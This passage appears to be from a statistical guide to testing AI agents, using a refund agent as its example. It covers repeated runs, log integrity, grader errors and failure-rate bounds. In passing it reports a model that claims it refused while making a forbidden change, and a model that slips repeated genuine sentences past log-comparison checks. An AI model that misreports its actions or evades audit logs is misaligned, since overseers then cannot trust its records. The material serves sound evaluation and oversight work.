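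Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the limit for code-writing language models in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems with each of two prompts. For a typical model, ρ was about 0.74, so unlimited repetition would reduce the variance of its score by a factor of at most 1.34 and narrow its confidence interval by at most 14%. For the most variable model, the interval could narrow by at most 23%. Repeats added little because about 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs.

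These figures come from one benchmark run at a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random. Repeated runs would probably add more at a higher temperature or with more problems of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues studied single answers, not agents that use tools over many steps.

### The best number of repeats for the money

Let a be the cost of creating a case and b the cost of a run, so that K cases with r runs each cost K(a + rb). With the design effect included, the variance of the average is (σ²/K) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/r], where σ² is the variance of a single run. With a fixed budget, K is the budget divided by (a + rb), so the variance is proportional to

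(a + rb) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/r] = aρ + b(1 − ρ) + rbρ + a(1 − ρ)/r.

Only the last two terms depend on r. One rises with r and the other falls, and their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at

r = √[(a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

Suppose a refund case costs £20 to write and check, and each run costs £1. The best number of runs per case is 4 or 5 at ρ = 0.5 and about 9 at ρ = 0.2. The testers' 30 cases with ten runs each cost £900. The same budget would have covered 36 cases with five runs each. At ρ = 0.5, this would have raised the effective size from 55 to 60 with 120 fewer runs.

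The gain is small because the variance changes little near the optimum. One run per case isn't always best, because new cases can be expensive. Running 300 cases once each gives an effective size of 300 but costs £6,300, or £21 per effective run. Running 36 cases five times each costs £15 per effective run. If the retailer can generate cases automatically from its log for £2 each, the best number of repeats falls to one or two.

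The same reasoning gives the best number of cases per family. If a new family costs an extra £60 to devise, that number is √[(60/20) × v₂/v₁], or about two with the variances above. The best number of runs per case becomes √[20 × v₃/v₂], or about six.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that already exist, so adding more takes no writing. The questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the score. A planner that began with a pilot of 30 questions therefore added all of the remaining 170 before adding different wordings of the prompt.

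To use the formula, testers need an estimate of ρ, and they can't get one from a single run per case. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five runs on each task always agree, one run per task gives the same score as five, but testers can't know that from one run per task. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend running a pilot with two or three runs per problem and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. In their data, such a pilot on half the problems predicted ρ on the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

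A pilot can also show which cases to repeat more often. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) runs every task a few times and then gives more of the remaining runs to tasks with more variable outcomes. This makes the average score on a fixed set of tasks more precise, but a simple version of the rule could miss rare failures. A refund case that passed all its pilot runs would show no variation and get no further runs, even if the agent makes an unauthorised payment on it one time in twenty.

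### Qiu's test of concentrated benchmarks

The formulas rely on testers being able to predict the effect of shared sources before they run the test. Qiu checked this on real results from GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths questions into templates whose names and numbers can change. Qiu had a small maths model attempt 20 variants of each of 250 templates, then simulated thousands of evaluations by drawing 100 problems at a time. The simulated evaluations all had the same mix of difficulty and 16 attempts per problem, and differed only in the number of templates.

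| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (percentage points) | How often the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

An evaluator with problems from only ten templates would thus publish a 95% interval that misses the true value about half the time. The interval's width would not reveal the problem, because it stays between 13 and 14 points in all four designs. Adding variants would hardly help, since going from five to ten problems per template, with the number of templates fixed, lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

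Qiu estimated ρ from 15 of the original questions to predict the spread, then tested the prediction on templates from the other 85. With ρ = 0.74, the standard deviation of the 10 × 10 design should be 2.77 times that of the 100 × 1 design, which is the square root of the design effect. The measured ratio was 3.52. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the 100 × 1 design used a large share of those available, including 30 of the 40 hardest. Two such samples therefore share many templates, so their scores differ less than the formula predicts, which raises the ratio.

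Survey statisticians handle this with a finite-population correction, which multiplies the variance between sources by 1 − t/T when testers draw t of the T sources that exist. With the correction, Qiu's predicted ratio was 3.49, almost equal to the measured ratio. These figures are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions, and single predictions were off by up to 16%. If the retailer's refund policy has 12 rules and the test covers 10 of them, the correction reduces the variance between rules to a sixth. The testers can use it only for claims about those 12 rules, not for claims that extend to next year's rules.

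Shared sources mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories. Qiu simulated 40-task evaluations using the published results of 129 coding agents. The standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 random tasks and 9.0 points when all 40 came from two repositories, so the tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Spreading the tasks over eight repositories gave a slightly smaller standard deviation than random selection because it kept the mix of repositories nearly constant.

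Testers can also use results from earlier agents to plan without a pilot. On SWE-bench, the results of ten earlier agents predicted the typical increase in spread for the other 119 to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Predictions from three earlier agents were almost as accurate. But individual agents varied widely, and Qiu warns that a ρ measured for one model may not suit another. On GSM-Symbolic, the pilot took 2,560 model calls and a full evaluation only 1,600, so a pilot is worthwhile only if testers reuse its estimate. The refund testers can take ρ for ordinary task success from earlier versions of their agent, without new runs.

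An outside estimate of ρ is most valuable when a test has few sources. Intervals made by resampling whole repositories from the test itself contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, because differences between repositories can't be estimated from a single repository. When Qiu instead multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect from the pilot, coverage on the concentrated designs rose to 93–98% on GSM-Symbolic and about 94% on SWE-bench.

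That correction failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage reached only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Estimates of ρ for pass@16 ranged from 0 to 0.61 depending on which questions were in the pilot, and Qiu couldn't fully separate the effect of this variation from flaws in the formula. The refund testers could have the same problem if they report the share of cases that the agent fails at least once in ten attempts, because that is the same kind of measure.

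Accurate predictions also don't prove that shared sources cause the spread. On MATH-500, the formula predicted a ratio of 3.14, fairly close to the measured 2.87, but the extra spread came from the changing mix of problems. Testers who overlook this may spend their budget on new templates when they could have removed the variation by keeping the mix fixed.

### Performance on a fixed set of cases

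The discussion so far concerns claims about requests beyond the test, but some testers care only about the cases they have. A bank, for example, might want to know how an agent handles the 40 transactions its regulator has specified. The choice of cases then adds no uncertainty, and more runs can make the estimate as precise as the bank wants. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the test cases themselves and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy beyond them.

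Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with success rates spread between 0 and 100%, and ran each task 20 times. The average success rate was 48%. Its standard error was 2.0 percentage points as an estimate for those 20 tasks and 7.3 points as an estimate for all tasks of that kind. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave 2.5 points, which is too large for the first estimate and too small for the second. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in real results, where the interval from pooled runs was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

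Readers can easily mistake an interval that covers only repeated runs for one that also covers new tasks. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that program business software, runs its full set of tasks five times and calculates a 95% interval from the five overall scores. The paper states that this interval reflects only variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks. A buyer who wants to know how the agent would do on other tasks needs a wider interval.

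### Finding intermittent failures

Repeats can reveal failures that a single run would miss, as Khurdi's damage-producing tasks showed. Suppose the refund agent has a fault that affects 5% of requests and causes a critical failure in a fifth of the runs on those requests. The overall critical failure rate is then 1%. If the testers run 30 randomly drawn cases once each, they have a 26% chance of seeing a failure. Ten runs per case raise the chance to 75%. More repeats cannot raise it above 79%, because there is a 21% chance that the fault affects none of the 30 cases.

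With a budget of 300 runs, new cases are still better, but only slightly. The chance of seeing a failure is 95% with 300 cases run once each and 92% with 100 cases run three times each. Repetition is therefore a good way to find intermittent failures when cases are scarce or expensive, or when the testers already suspect a particular case. It is also the only way to learn how often a known problem recurs. For example, a developer who has seen one unauthorised payment can rerun that case 50 times before and after a repair.

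### Repeated success

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which reports running agents ten times on each of 500 tasks, describes two measures of repeated attempts at a task. If an agent's success probability on the task is q, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − q)^k, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, q^k. Testers average each measure over the tasks.

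Neither measure can be calculated from the average success rate alone. Suppose one version of the refund agent completes every case 90% of the time, while another always completes the same 27 of the 30 cases and always fails the other three. Both complete 90% of runs, but the chance of completing a randomly chosen case ten times in a row is 35% for the first version and 90% for the second.

Real agents differ almost as much. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on Thinkingbox-Bench, which has 507 simulated business tasks such as refunds and booking changes. Each model attempted every task 20 times. A second language model played the customer, whose wording varied between runs, and a program checked the final state of the database.

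| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, but Claude Opus 5 succeeded on every run for almost twice as many tasks. The averages of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are just as close, but their rates of repeated success differ by more than a factor of three. GPT-6 Astra either succeeded on every run or failed on every run for 75% of the tasks, compared with 20% for Kimi-K3. Repeated runs therefore add much less information about GPT-6 Astra than about Kimi-K3, and a tester with a limited budget should repeat GPT-6 Astra's tasks less often.

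The third column uses the number of tasks that each model solved in all 20 runs, because the published pass^20 values are harder to compare. Li and colleagues say they estimate pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs then contributes 36%, even though the agent failed it once. Milletarì and Kundu show that this method overestimates pass^k on average. The unbiased alternative is the share of all possible sets of k observed runs that contain only successes, which is zero for that task when k is 20. The published value for Claude Opus 5 equals the share of tasks it solved in all 20 runs, but the published values for the other three models are higher than their shares. Li and colleagues therefore seem to have used different methods for different models.

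Pass^k suits an agent that repeats the same job, such as reconciling the same accounts every night. Testers then need many runs per task as well as many tasks. A retailer's customer makes each refund request only once, so the failure rate in use depends on average performance across different requests. Pass@k suits work where someone can check each attempt and discard the bad ones. *BC-Bench* leaves out pass@k because success after several retries doesn't match how its users work. Pass@k would be even less suitable for refunds, where a correct second attempt doesn't recover money already paid to a fraudster.

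### Comparing two versions

Repeats are also more valuable when testers compare two versions of an agent on the same cases. A hard case lowers both scores, so much of the variation between cases cancels out in the difference, while the random variation between runs does not. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the variation between runs was usually larger than the remaining variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, if each model answers once and the analysis ignores that the questions are the same, two models with scores near 50% must differ by about 12 points to be distinguishable. Comparing the models question by question and averaging many answers to each question cuts this to 2 to 4 points.

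The effect was even stronger for closely related models. Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, and the error due to the choice of questions was about a sixth of the error due to variation between runs. This implies a ρ of about 0.03 for the difference between the models. If a case costs 20 times as much as a run, the formula for the best number of repeats then gives 27 instead of 4 or 5. The refund testers can therefore rerun their 30 cases many times with both prompts if they want to know whether a new prompt makes ordinary mistakes less common, though the result would apply only to requests like those 30.

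### Where the refund testers should spend next

The three disputed claims are the weakest part of the refund test. They belong to one family, so with correlations of 0.5 and 0.2, their 30 runs are worth about 3.2 independent runs. If the retailer offered another £500 and the testers spent it on 500 more runs of the same claims, that number would rise to 3.3. If they used the same £500 to draw 20 unrelated disputed claims from the log and run each five times, the new claims alone would be worth about 33 independent runs.

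## Checking that the records would show a failure

The refund testers count 300 clean runs because they found no critical failure in the records. They would have counted the same number if an unauthorised payment had been missing from the records, or if the grader had passed it. The value of the count therefore depends on the detection probability d, the chance that the testers record and count a failure that occurred.

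If a run fails with probability p and the testers detect a share d of failures, each run produces a recorded failure with probability d × p. The 300 clean records then put a bound of 0.99% on d × p, and the bound on the failure rate itself is

0.99% / d.

The bound is 1.24% at d = 0.8 and 1.99% at d = 0.5. If d is zero, the records place no limit on the failure rate. A clean record looks the same whatever the value of d, so the testers need separate checks to estimate it.

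A failure can go undetected in three ways. The run may leave no usable record, for instance because the logging program crashed. The record may omit some of the agent's actions, such as a payment made between a lookup and a closing message. Or the record may be complete, but the grader (the program, model or person that decides between pass and fail) wrongly passes the run. If 95% of failing runs leave a record, 95% of those records contain the payment, and the grader flags 90% of the recorded payments, then d is the product of these rates, about 0.81.

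### What a signed log proves

Engineers often try to make records trustworthy by making them hard to alter. In a hash chain, each log entry includes a short fingerprint, or hash, of the entry before it, so changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain from that point on. A digital signature adds proof of who vouched for the entries. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks logs by this kind of protection, from none to append-only to hash-chained to signed.

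All of these methods protect existing entries, but they can't reveal an event that nobody entered. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the refund agent makes two authorised payments and logs both. In the other, it also makes a third, unauthorised payment that never enters the log. The two logs are identical, down to the hashes and signatures, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. Since "no unauthorised payments" is false in one of them, the log alone can't support that claim. Refuting the claim is easier, because it takes only one payment that no approval in a complete list covers.

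*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a working agent. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a harness for programming agents. A harness is the code that runs an agent, calls its tools and writes its log. They then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but comparing the log with one the researchers had kept outside the harness exposed all 28 faults.

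That was the easiest of their tests, because they knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before any of the records existed, then examined the records one at a time. The comparison found 64 of 66 altered records and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones.

Logs also lose content when nobody interferes. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 runs had gaps in their records. The harness doesn't carry out a rejected call, so it is less serious than a hidden payment. But the refund testers would want to know about rejected attempts at unauthorised payments, because near misses are among the few sources of evidence about the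 clustering of rare failures.

Careful reading doesn't reveal such gaps. Dai and colleagues asked two models whether individual logs were faithful accounts of the run. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of the 13 complete logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete logs and 11 of the 14 complete ones. The samples are small, but neither model clearly distinguished incomplete logs from complete ones.

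### Registering every run before it starts

Testers can notice that a record is missing only if they know how many to expect. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) defines coverage as the share of expected events that have a valid record. Brömme warns against inferring the expected number from the log, because events with no record would then be left out of both the numerator and the denominator. If 12 of the refund agent's 300 runs left no record, coverage would be 288 out of 300, or 96%, when measured against a list made before the test, but 288 out of 288, or 100%, when measured against the log.

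The testers should therefore enter every run in a register before it starts, with its number, test case and agent version. They should keep the register where the test software can't change it. Afterwards they match each entry with one outcome, which may be a pass, a failure, a crash or a missing record. Each retry needs its own entry, because otherwise a tester could repeat a failed run and keep only the attempt that passed.

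Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, built a system of this kind and first applied it to 1,392 existing records of simulated hotel sales between buyer and seller agents. The program recalculated the economic results exactly for every record, starting from the seller's pricing policy for 600 scripted runs and from the recorded offers for the other 792. It also reproduced all five verdicts of an earlier manual audit. One verdict was that a comparison between two groups of runs was invalid because the groups had used different formats for offers, even though the figures were correct. Zhu and Chang acknowledge that matching the five verdicts shows that the program applies the audit's rules faithfully, not that it is accurate.

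In the re-analysis, the researchers could not establish whether any runs were missing from the 1,392, because they had to reconstruct the list of expected runs afterwards. They therefore carried out 30 new runs and registered each one before the model started. With all 30 records present, the program confirmed that coverage was complete. When they withheld the last record, the other 29 still formed a valid hash chain, but the program reported coverage as inconclusive because the register listed 30 runs. The extra work added 0.021% to the time the model needed, so time is a poor reason to skip it.

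A register covers only the runs that someone enters in it. If a tester first tries the agent in private and registers only the cases it handled well, the register and the log will still match. Zhu and Chang could not rule this out, and one operator held all the keys in their experiment. An outside party can reduce the risk by holding the register and comparing it with the model provider's records. When Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, every one matched their outside log exactly. A provider's list of calls could also reveal runs that nobody had registered.

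### Bounds when records are missing

Suppose the register lists 300 runs, of which 288 have clean records and 12 have none. If the testers drop the 12, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.03%, hardly different from the 0.99% that 300 clean runs would give. Dropping them is safe only if the records went missing for reasons unrelated to failure, such as a disk breaking overnight. But an agent that gets stuck in a loop and pays the same customer repeatedly is also more likely to hit a time limit and crash, which can lose the record. If an agent made an unauthorised payment in 4% of its runs and crashed the logger each time, 300 runs would leave an average of 12 missing records and 288 clean ones.

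The testers can instead count all 12 missing runs as failures, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of about 6.4% on the failure rate over 300 runs. Gao and Zhou use a similar method for benchmark scores, according to Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*. They report a range of scores, counting every undecidable record as a failure at the lower end and as a success at the upper end. For the refund agent, that range would run from 96% to 100%. It describes only these 300 runs, while the 6.4% bound also allows for chance.

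Most of the gap between 1.03% and 6.4% comes from not knowing what happened in 12 runs, and the testers can often narrow it by finding out. For example, the payment system may show that no money moved in 11 of them. If the last run remains unexplained, the testers count it as a failure, and the bound is 1.57%. Rerunning the 12 cases doesn't solve the problem, because it replaces runs that may have failed with new ones that may pass.

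### Comparing the log with the money

*AgentEval* (2026) opens by asking whether a refund agent that reports success moved the money exactly once. The agent's closing message isn't enough to establish that. The model in Khurdi's benchmark, for instance, said it had refused while making the forbidden change. The agent's request to the payment system isn't enough either, because a request to pay £60 doesn't prove that the system paid £60, or that it paid only once. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) finds that established benchmarks differ in whether they check the result. WebArena and AppWorld, for example, grade the state after the run, while MedAgentBench grades a change from the request that the agent issued and never reads back the result.

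The testers should therefore save the orders and the payment ledger at the start and end of every run, before the test software cleans up. In Khurdi's experiment, the software deletes the simulated database as soon as a run ends, so the measuring program copies the full database first.

They can then compare the log with the ledger in both directions. If a payment in the ledger has no entry in the log, the log is incomplete. If an entry has no matching payment, the log describes something that didn't happen. Each payment also needs its own entry. Dai and colleagues gave a model their comparison rules and asked it to slip false statements past them. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence got through, because the original rule checked only whether the outside log contained that sentence. A stricter rule, which let each outside entry match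 only once, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. A duplicate refund would get through the original rule in the same way, since two payments of £60 to one customer can both match a single log entry.

The independent record also has to come from the system that moves the money. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failed software test into a pass before either the model or the harness's log received the result. Their outside log of messages to the model therefore contained the false result too. Only their log of the computer's processes exposed it, in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to change. In the refund test, a faulty connection could report a payment as declined when it had gone through. The agent would tell the customer that the payment had failed, the log would record the same error, and only the payment system's own ledger would show the loss.

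A mismatch isn't always the agent's doing. In an example by Yue Zhao, an agent's signed log lists three emails, while the mail system shows four from the same account. The example leaves open whether the agent sent the fourth outside its logged route, the log lost an entry, or a person used the account. The refund testers can avoid this problem by giving the agent an account nobody else uses.

A log that lists every payment may still lack the details needed to judge one. Nian and colleagues distinguish the share of actions that appear in a log from the share of required details that the log keeps for each action. They show that if a rule depends on a detail the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events it contains. If the refund log omits who approved each payment, for example, the testers can't tell from it whether a payment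 was within the agent's authority. They can find such gaps before testing by checking which log field they would use to identify each failure they have defined.

### A grader that passed most failures

Chen found a serious grading error in his own experiment with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. To decide whether an agent has succeeded, τ-bench resets the database, carries out the correct solution and compares the result with what the agent left behind. The database then stays in the state produced by the correct solution. This causes no problem in the benchmark's own software, which grades each run once. But Chen's software graded the run again after the session had ended, and this second check compared the correct solution with itself, so an agent that changed nothing would pass the database check.

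The experiment had 4,320 runs by four agents. Chen could not repeat them, because the provider doesn't guarantee that a model stays the same, but he could replay the recorded actions on a clean database. All 33,402 responses from the simulated tools exactly matched the original records, which is good evidence that the replay was faithful. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

For a safety claim, the number of missed failures matters more than the drop in the average. The replay showed that 1,491 runs had failed. The original grading had passed 1,244 of them, so it had detected only 17% of failures. If the refund agent's grader had the same detection rate, the agent's 0.99% would become 6.0%.

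The error also affected the comparison between agents. The correction took 24 points off one agent's success rate and almost 34 off another's. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, although its original lead had been too small to be meaningful. Subtracting the same number from every score would not have corrected them. Testers who compare two versions of an agent can't assume that a faulty grader affects both equally.

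Chen suggests two inexpensive tests that would have caught the error. Testers can grade the same finished run twice to check that the verdict stays the same, and they can check that the database still holds what the agent left there. Neither test needs a model or a human reviewer.

### Planting known failures

Testers can estimate the detection probability most directly by creating failures on purpose and counting how many they catch. For the refund test, a scripted agent could pay more than its limit and then send a polite closing message, pay the same refund twice, or edit the field that records a manager's approval. These runs should pass through the real tools, logging and grading, mixed in with ordinary runs. If the testers only edit finished records, they test the grader but not the logging. They also need scripted runs with correct behaviour, because a grader that fails everything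 would catch every planted failure.

When the testers catch every planted failure, the zero-failure formula gives a lower bound on the detection probability, d. If they catch all 28, the 95% lower bound is 0.05^(1/28), or 89.9%. Dividing the 0.99% bound by 89.9% gives 1.11%. Because that figure combines two 95% bounds, it is only guaranteed at 90% confidence. The table uses two 97.5% bounds instead, so that the combined figure is guaranteed at 95%.

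| Planted failures, all detected | Lower bound on d (97.5%) | Bound on the failure rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69.2% | 1.77% |
| 28 | 87.7% | 1.39% |
| 100 | 96.4% | 1.27% |
| 300 | 98.8% | 1.24% |

Going from 10 to 28 planted failures helps much more than going from 100 to 300. Missing one of the 28 would raise the bound from 1.39% to 1.50%. After a miss, the testers should repair the fault that caused it and plant a new set.

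These bounds hold only for failures like the planted ones, and planted failures can be related, as test cases can. The 28 faults in Dai and colleagues' experiment were of two kinds, which the researchers caught by comparing the logs in opposite directions. They caught all 14 omissions, which on their own support a detection probability of at least 81%. But those omissions all came from one harness that left out the same type of entry, so a method that caught one was likely to catch the rest. Similarly, refund testers who planted 28 copies of one overpayment would learn little about their ability to detect duplicate payments.

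Chen's work shows how correlated test cases can distort a detection rate. He wrote 21 faulty versions of a grader, in seven classes, and ran his checks on each in three settings. The fault made a measurable difference in 57 of the 63 combinations, and the checks caught 54 of those, or 95%. All three misses came from the same faulty version, in which the grader hid its own internal error. One of the checks could run only if that error was visible, so it recorded the case as "not applicable". The three misses therefore reflect a single gap in the checks, counted once in each setting. Chen rightly treats the 95% as a result for the faults he constructed, not as a detection rate for unknown ones.

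### Reviewing a sample of passes

Planted failures can't reveal a kind of failure that the testers never imagined, so people should also review a sample of real runs. The sample has to come from runs recorded as passes, because a safety claim depends on how many of those were wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, to see whether the agent, the grader or the task was at fault. This can show that agents deserve higher scores, but as the paper points out, it can't estimate how many recorded successes were wrong.

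Some wrong passes are easy to find automatically. In pilot experiments for *OmniStepBench* (2026), a model judge gave credit for empty outputs, runs with no substantive action, and runs missing required files. The benchmark now uses fixed rules to flag suspicious scores and sends them to a judge from a different model family, which can reduce the score to zero. However, a run that triggers no rule keeps its score. An unauthorised payment with a full log and a convincing explanation might look normal, so testers still need to review a random sample of passes.

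A random review can miss rare failures. If people examine 60 of the refund agent's 300 passes and find nothing wrong, then at 95% confidence as many as 13 of the 300 (4.3%) could still be hidden failures, so this review can't support a bound near 1% without other evidence. Random review is better at finding faults that affect many runs, such as the one in Chen's grader, where 31% of the recorded passes were wrong. A random sample of ten of those passes would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one wrong pass. The refund testers should also review all 30 runs of disputed claims, where they most expect critical failures.

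Having the same model judge read each conversation several times may add little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, ten ratings by one judge on the benchmark VerifyBench were worth fewer than two independent ratings. Even for the judge whose repeated ratings were least correlated under the benchmark's own prompt, the study estimates that going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the equivalent number of independent ratings only from 1.81 to 1.89.

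For the refund test, suppose a judge catches 80% of skipped identity checks and the testers count a run as a failure if either of the judge's two readings flags it. If the readings were independent, together they would catch 96%. But a judge that misapplies the identity policy once will usually misapply it again. With a correlation of 0.8, close to the median for the seven judges in that study, the second reading misses 84% of what the first one missed, so together they catch only 83%.

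Agreement between repeated verdicts can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. The same study fitted a standard statistical model that infers a judge's error rates from its repeated ratings, treating them as independent. The model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set. Its 95% intervals for how often the judge accepted a wrong answer never contained the value calculated from human labels. Allowing for correlation gave much better results, but only when the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well.

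The refund testers also need a rule for unreadable verdicts. About 6% of the 52,500 ratings in the study contained no verdict that a program could extract. The choice between counting these as acceptances, counting them as rejections and dropping them changed a judge's total error rate by up to 6 percentage points. A change of that size is tolerable in a study of error rates near 10% or more, but not for a claim about a failure rate below 1%. The testers should send runs with unreadable verdicts to a person or count them as failures.

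Human labels helped more than extra ratings. For the weakest judges, labels on five to seven items cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 29 percentage points to 3. The researchers chose those items to match the true proportions of right and wrong answers, so a plain random sample would have helped less. The labels also didn't make the judges' ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The refund testers can therefore use a small human review to estimate how often their judge is wrong, but they need the payment ledger or a person who reads the run to find out which passes are wrong.

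## Calculating the bound when runs are correlated

Once the refund testers trust their records, they can correct the nominal bound of 0.99% for correlation. The correction requires ρ, which they can't estimate from a record with no failures.

Miller's clustered standard error doesn't give a useful upper bound when no run has failed, because it is then zero. A bootstrap has the same problem. It repeatedly resamples the test cases with replacement and recalculates the failure rate each time. If no case has a failure, every resample has a failure rate of 0%, so the upper bound is also 0%.

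*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a bootstrap over tasks to decide how many agent runs a model judge can grade without human review, if at most 10% or 20% of those grades may be wrong. In simulations, the error rate exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials, even with only 20 tasks. This is good evidence that the method works for limits of this size. But if the judge made no errors in the sample, the bootstrap would approve any limit, however low, so it can't bound an error rate when no errors have been observed.

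The testers therefore have to take ρ from other data or calculate the bound for a range of values. Gan and colleagues measured correlations between 0.25 and 0.81 for runs of the same task in six of their seven collections, and zero in the seventh, which had only 21 runs. These values describe ordinary task success, often with several agents attempting each task, so they are only a loose guide to how unauthorised payments would cluster.

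The refund testers have 30 cases with ten clean runs each, and they can calculate the bound in four ways. The figures below are not reweighted by usage.

### Using the effective sample size

The simplest correction puts the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula. At ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55 independent ones, and the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/54.5) = 5.3%.

At ρ = 0.1, the bound is 1.9%. This calculation is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. Two agents with the same failure rate and the same ρ can still differ in how likely they are to complete a set of runs without failing.

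### A beta-binomial model

A more exact calculation starts from the probability that a single case has no failures. *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) describes the usual assumption that each group of outcomes has its own randomly drawn probability, and that outcomes within a group are independent given that probability. For the refund agent, let q be the failure rate on one case, which varies across cases with mean p and variance ρp(1 − p).

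The mean and variance of q don't determine the chance of ten clean runs, so the testers have to assume a full distribution. The common choice is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to q^(a − 1) × (1 − q)^(b − 1). It has mean p = a/(a + b) and variance p(1 − p)/(a + b + 1), so ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). Let s = a + b. Then s = (1 − ρ)/ρ and a = sp.

The first run of a case fails with probability p. If it passes, the case is more likely to be one with a low failure rate. By Bayes' rule, each clean run multiplies the density by 1 − q, which adds one to b. After j clean runs, the next run therefore fails with probability

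a/(a + b + j) = sp/(s + j).

To stay clean for m runs, a case has to pass each of them in turn, which happens with probability

[1 − p] × [1 − sp/(s + 1)] × … × [1 − sp/(s + m − 1)].

The testers raise this product to the power of 30, the number of cases, set the result equal to 0.05 and solve for p on a computer.

At ρ = 0.5, s is 1, and the failure chances of successive runs are p, p/2, p/3, down to p/10. They add up to 2.93p, so ten clean runs of one case are about as likely as 2.93 independent clean runs. The whole test is then equivalent to 88 independent runs, and the bound is 3.4%. At ρ = 0.1, ten runs of one case are equivalent to about seven independent ones, and the bound is 1.4%.

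Zhou and colleagues tested the beta-binomial model on real results. It used the spread of outcomes over five runs to reproduce the share of programming problems that each of 16 AI models solved every time, with an average error of 1.0 percentage point. A calculation that treated all problems as equally hard was wrong by about 34 points. When the researchers estimated the spread from only two of the five runs, the beta-binomial error rose to 2.3 points. These results are encouraging because avoiding critical failures in every run is the same kind of outcome as solving a problem in every run. But the AI models failed often on the programming problems, and their results don't show whether rare critical failures follow a beta distribution.

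### When a few cases cause all the failures

If a fault instead affects a small share g of requests, and the agent fails half of its runs on those and none on the rest, then p is g/2. The agent passes all ten runs on an affected case with probability 1/1,024, so nearly every clean case is unaffected. When g is 9.5%, the probability that all thirty cases are clean is 5%, so the bound on p is 4.8%.

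The correlation ρ in this example is 0.475. With the same ρ and 300 clean runs, the beta-binomial model gives a bound of only 3.2%. The beta distribution spreads the failures over many cases, including some with low failure rates, so a sample of 30 cases will usually contain a few of them. When the failures are concentrated in a few cases, the sample is more likely to miss them all.

The benefit of more runs per case also depends on the model. With 100 clean runs per case instead of ten, the beta-binomial bound at ρ = 0.5 falls from 3.4% to 1.9%. The bound for the concentrated fault stays at 4.8%, because ten runs were already enough to expose any affected case in the test.

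For a given p and ρ, a clean record is most likely when all the affected cases have one failure rate h and the rest never fail. That rate has to be

h = p + ρ(1 − p),

which is also the chance that a second run of a case fails if the first did. Under this pattern, a case stays clean for m runs with probability

1 − (p/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^m].

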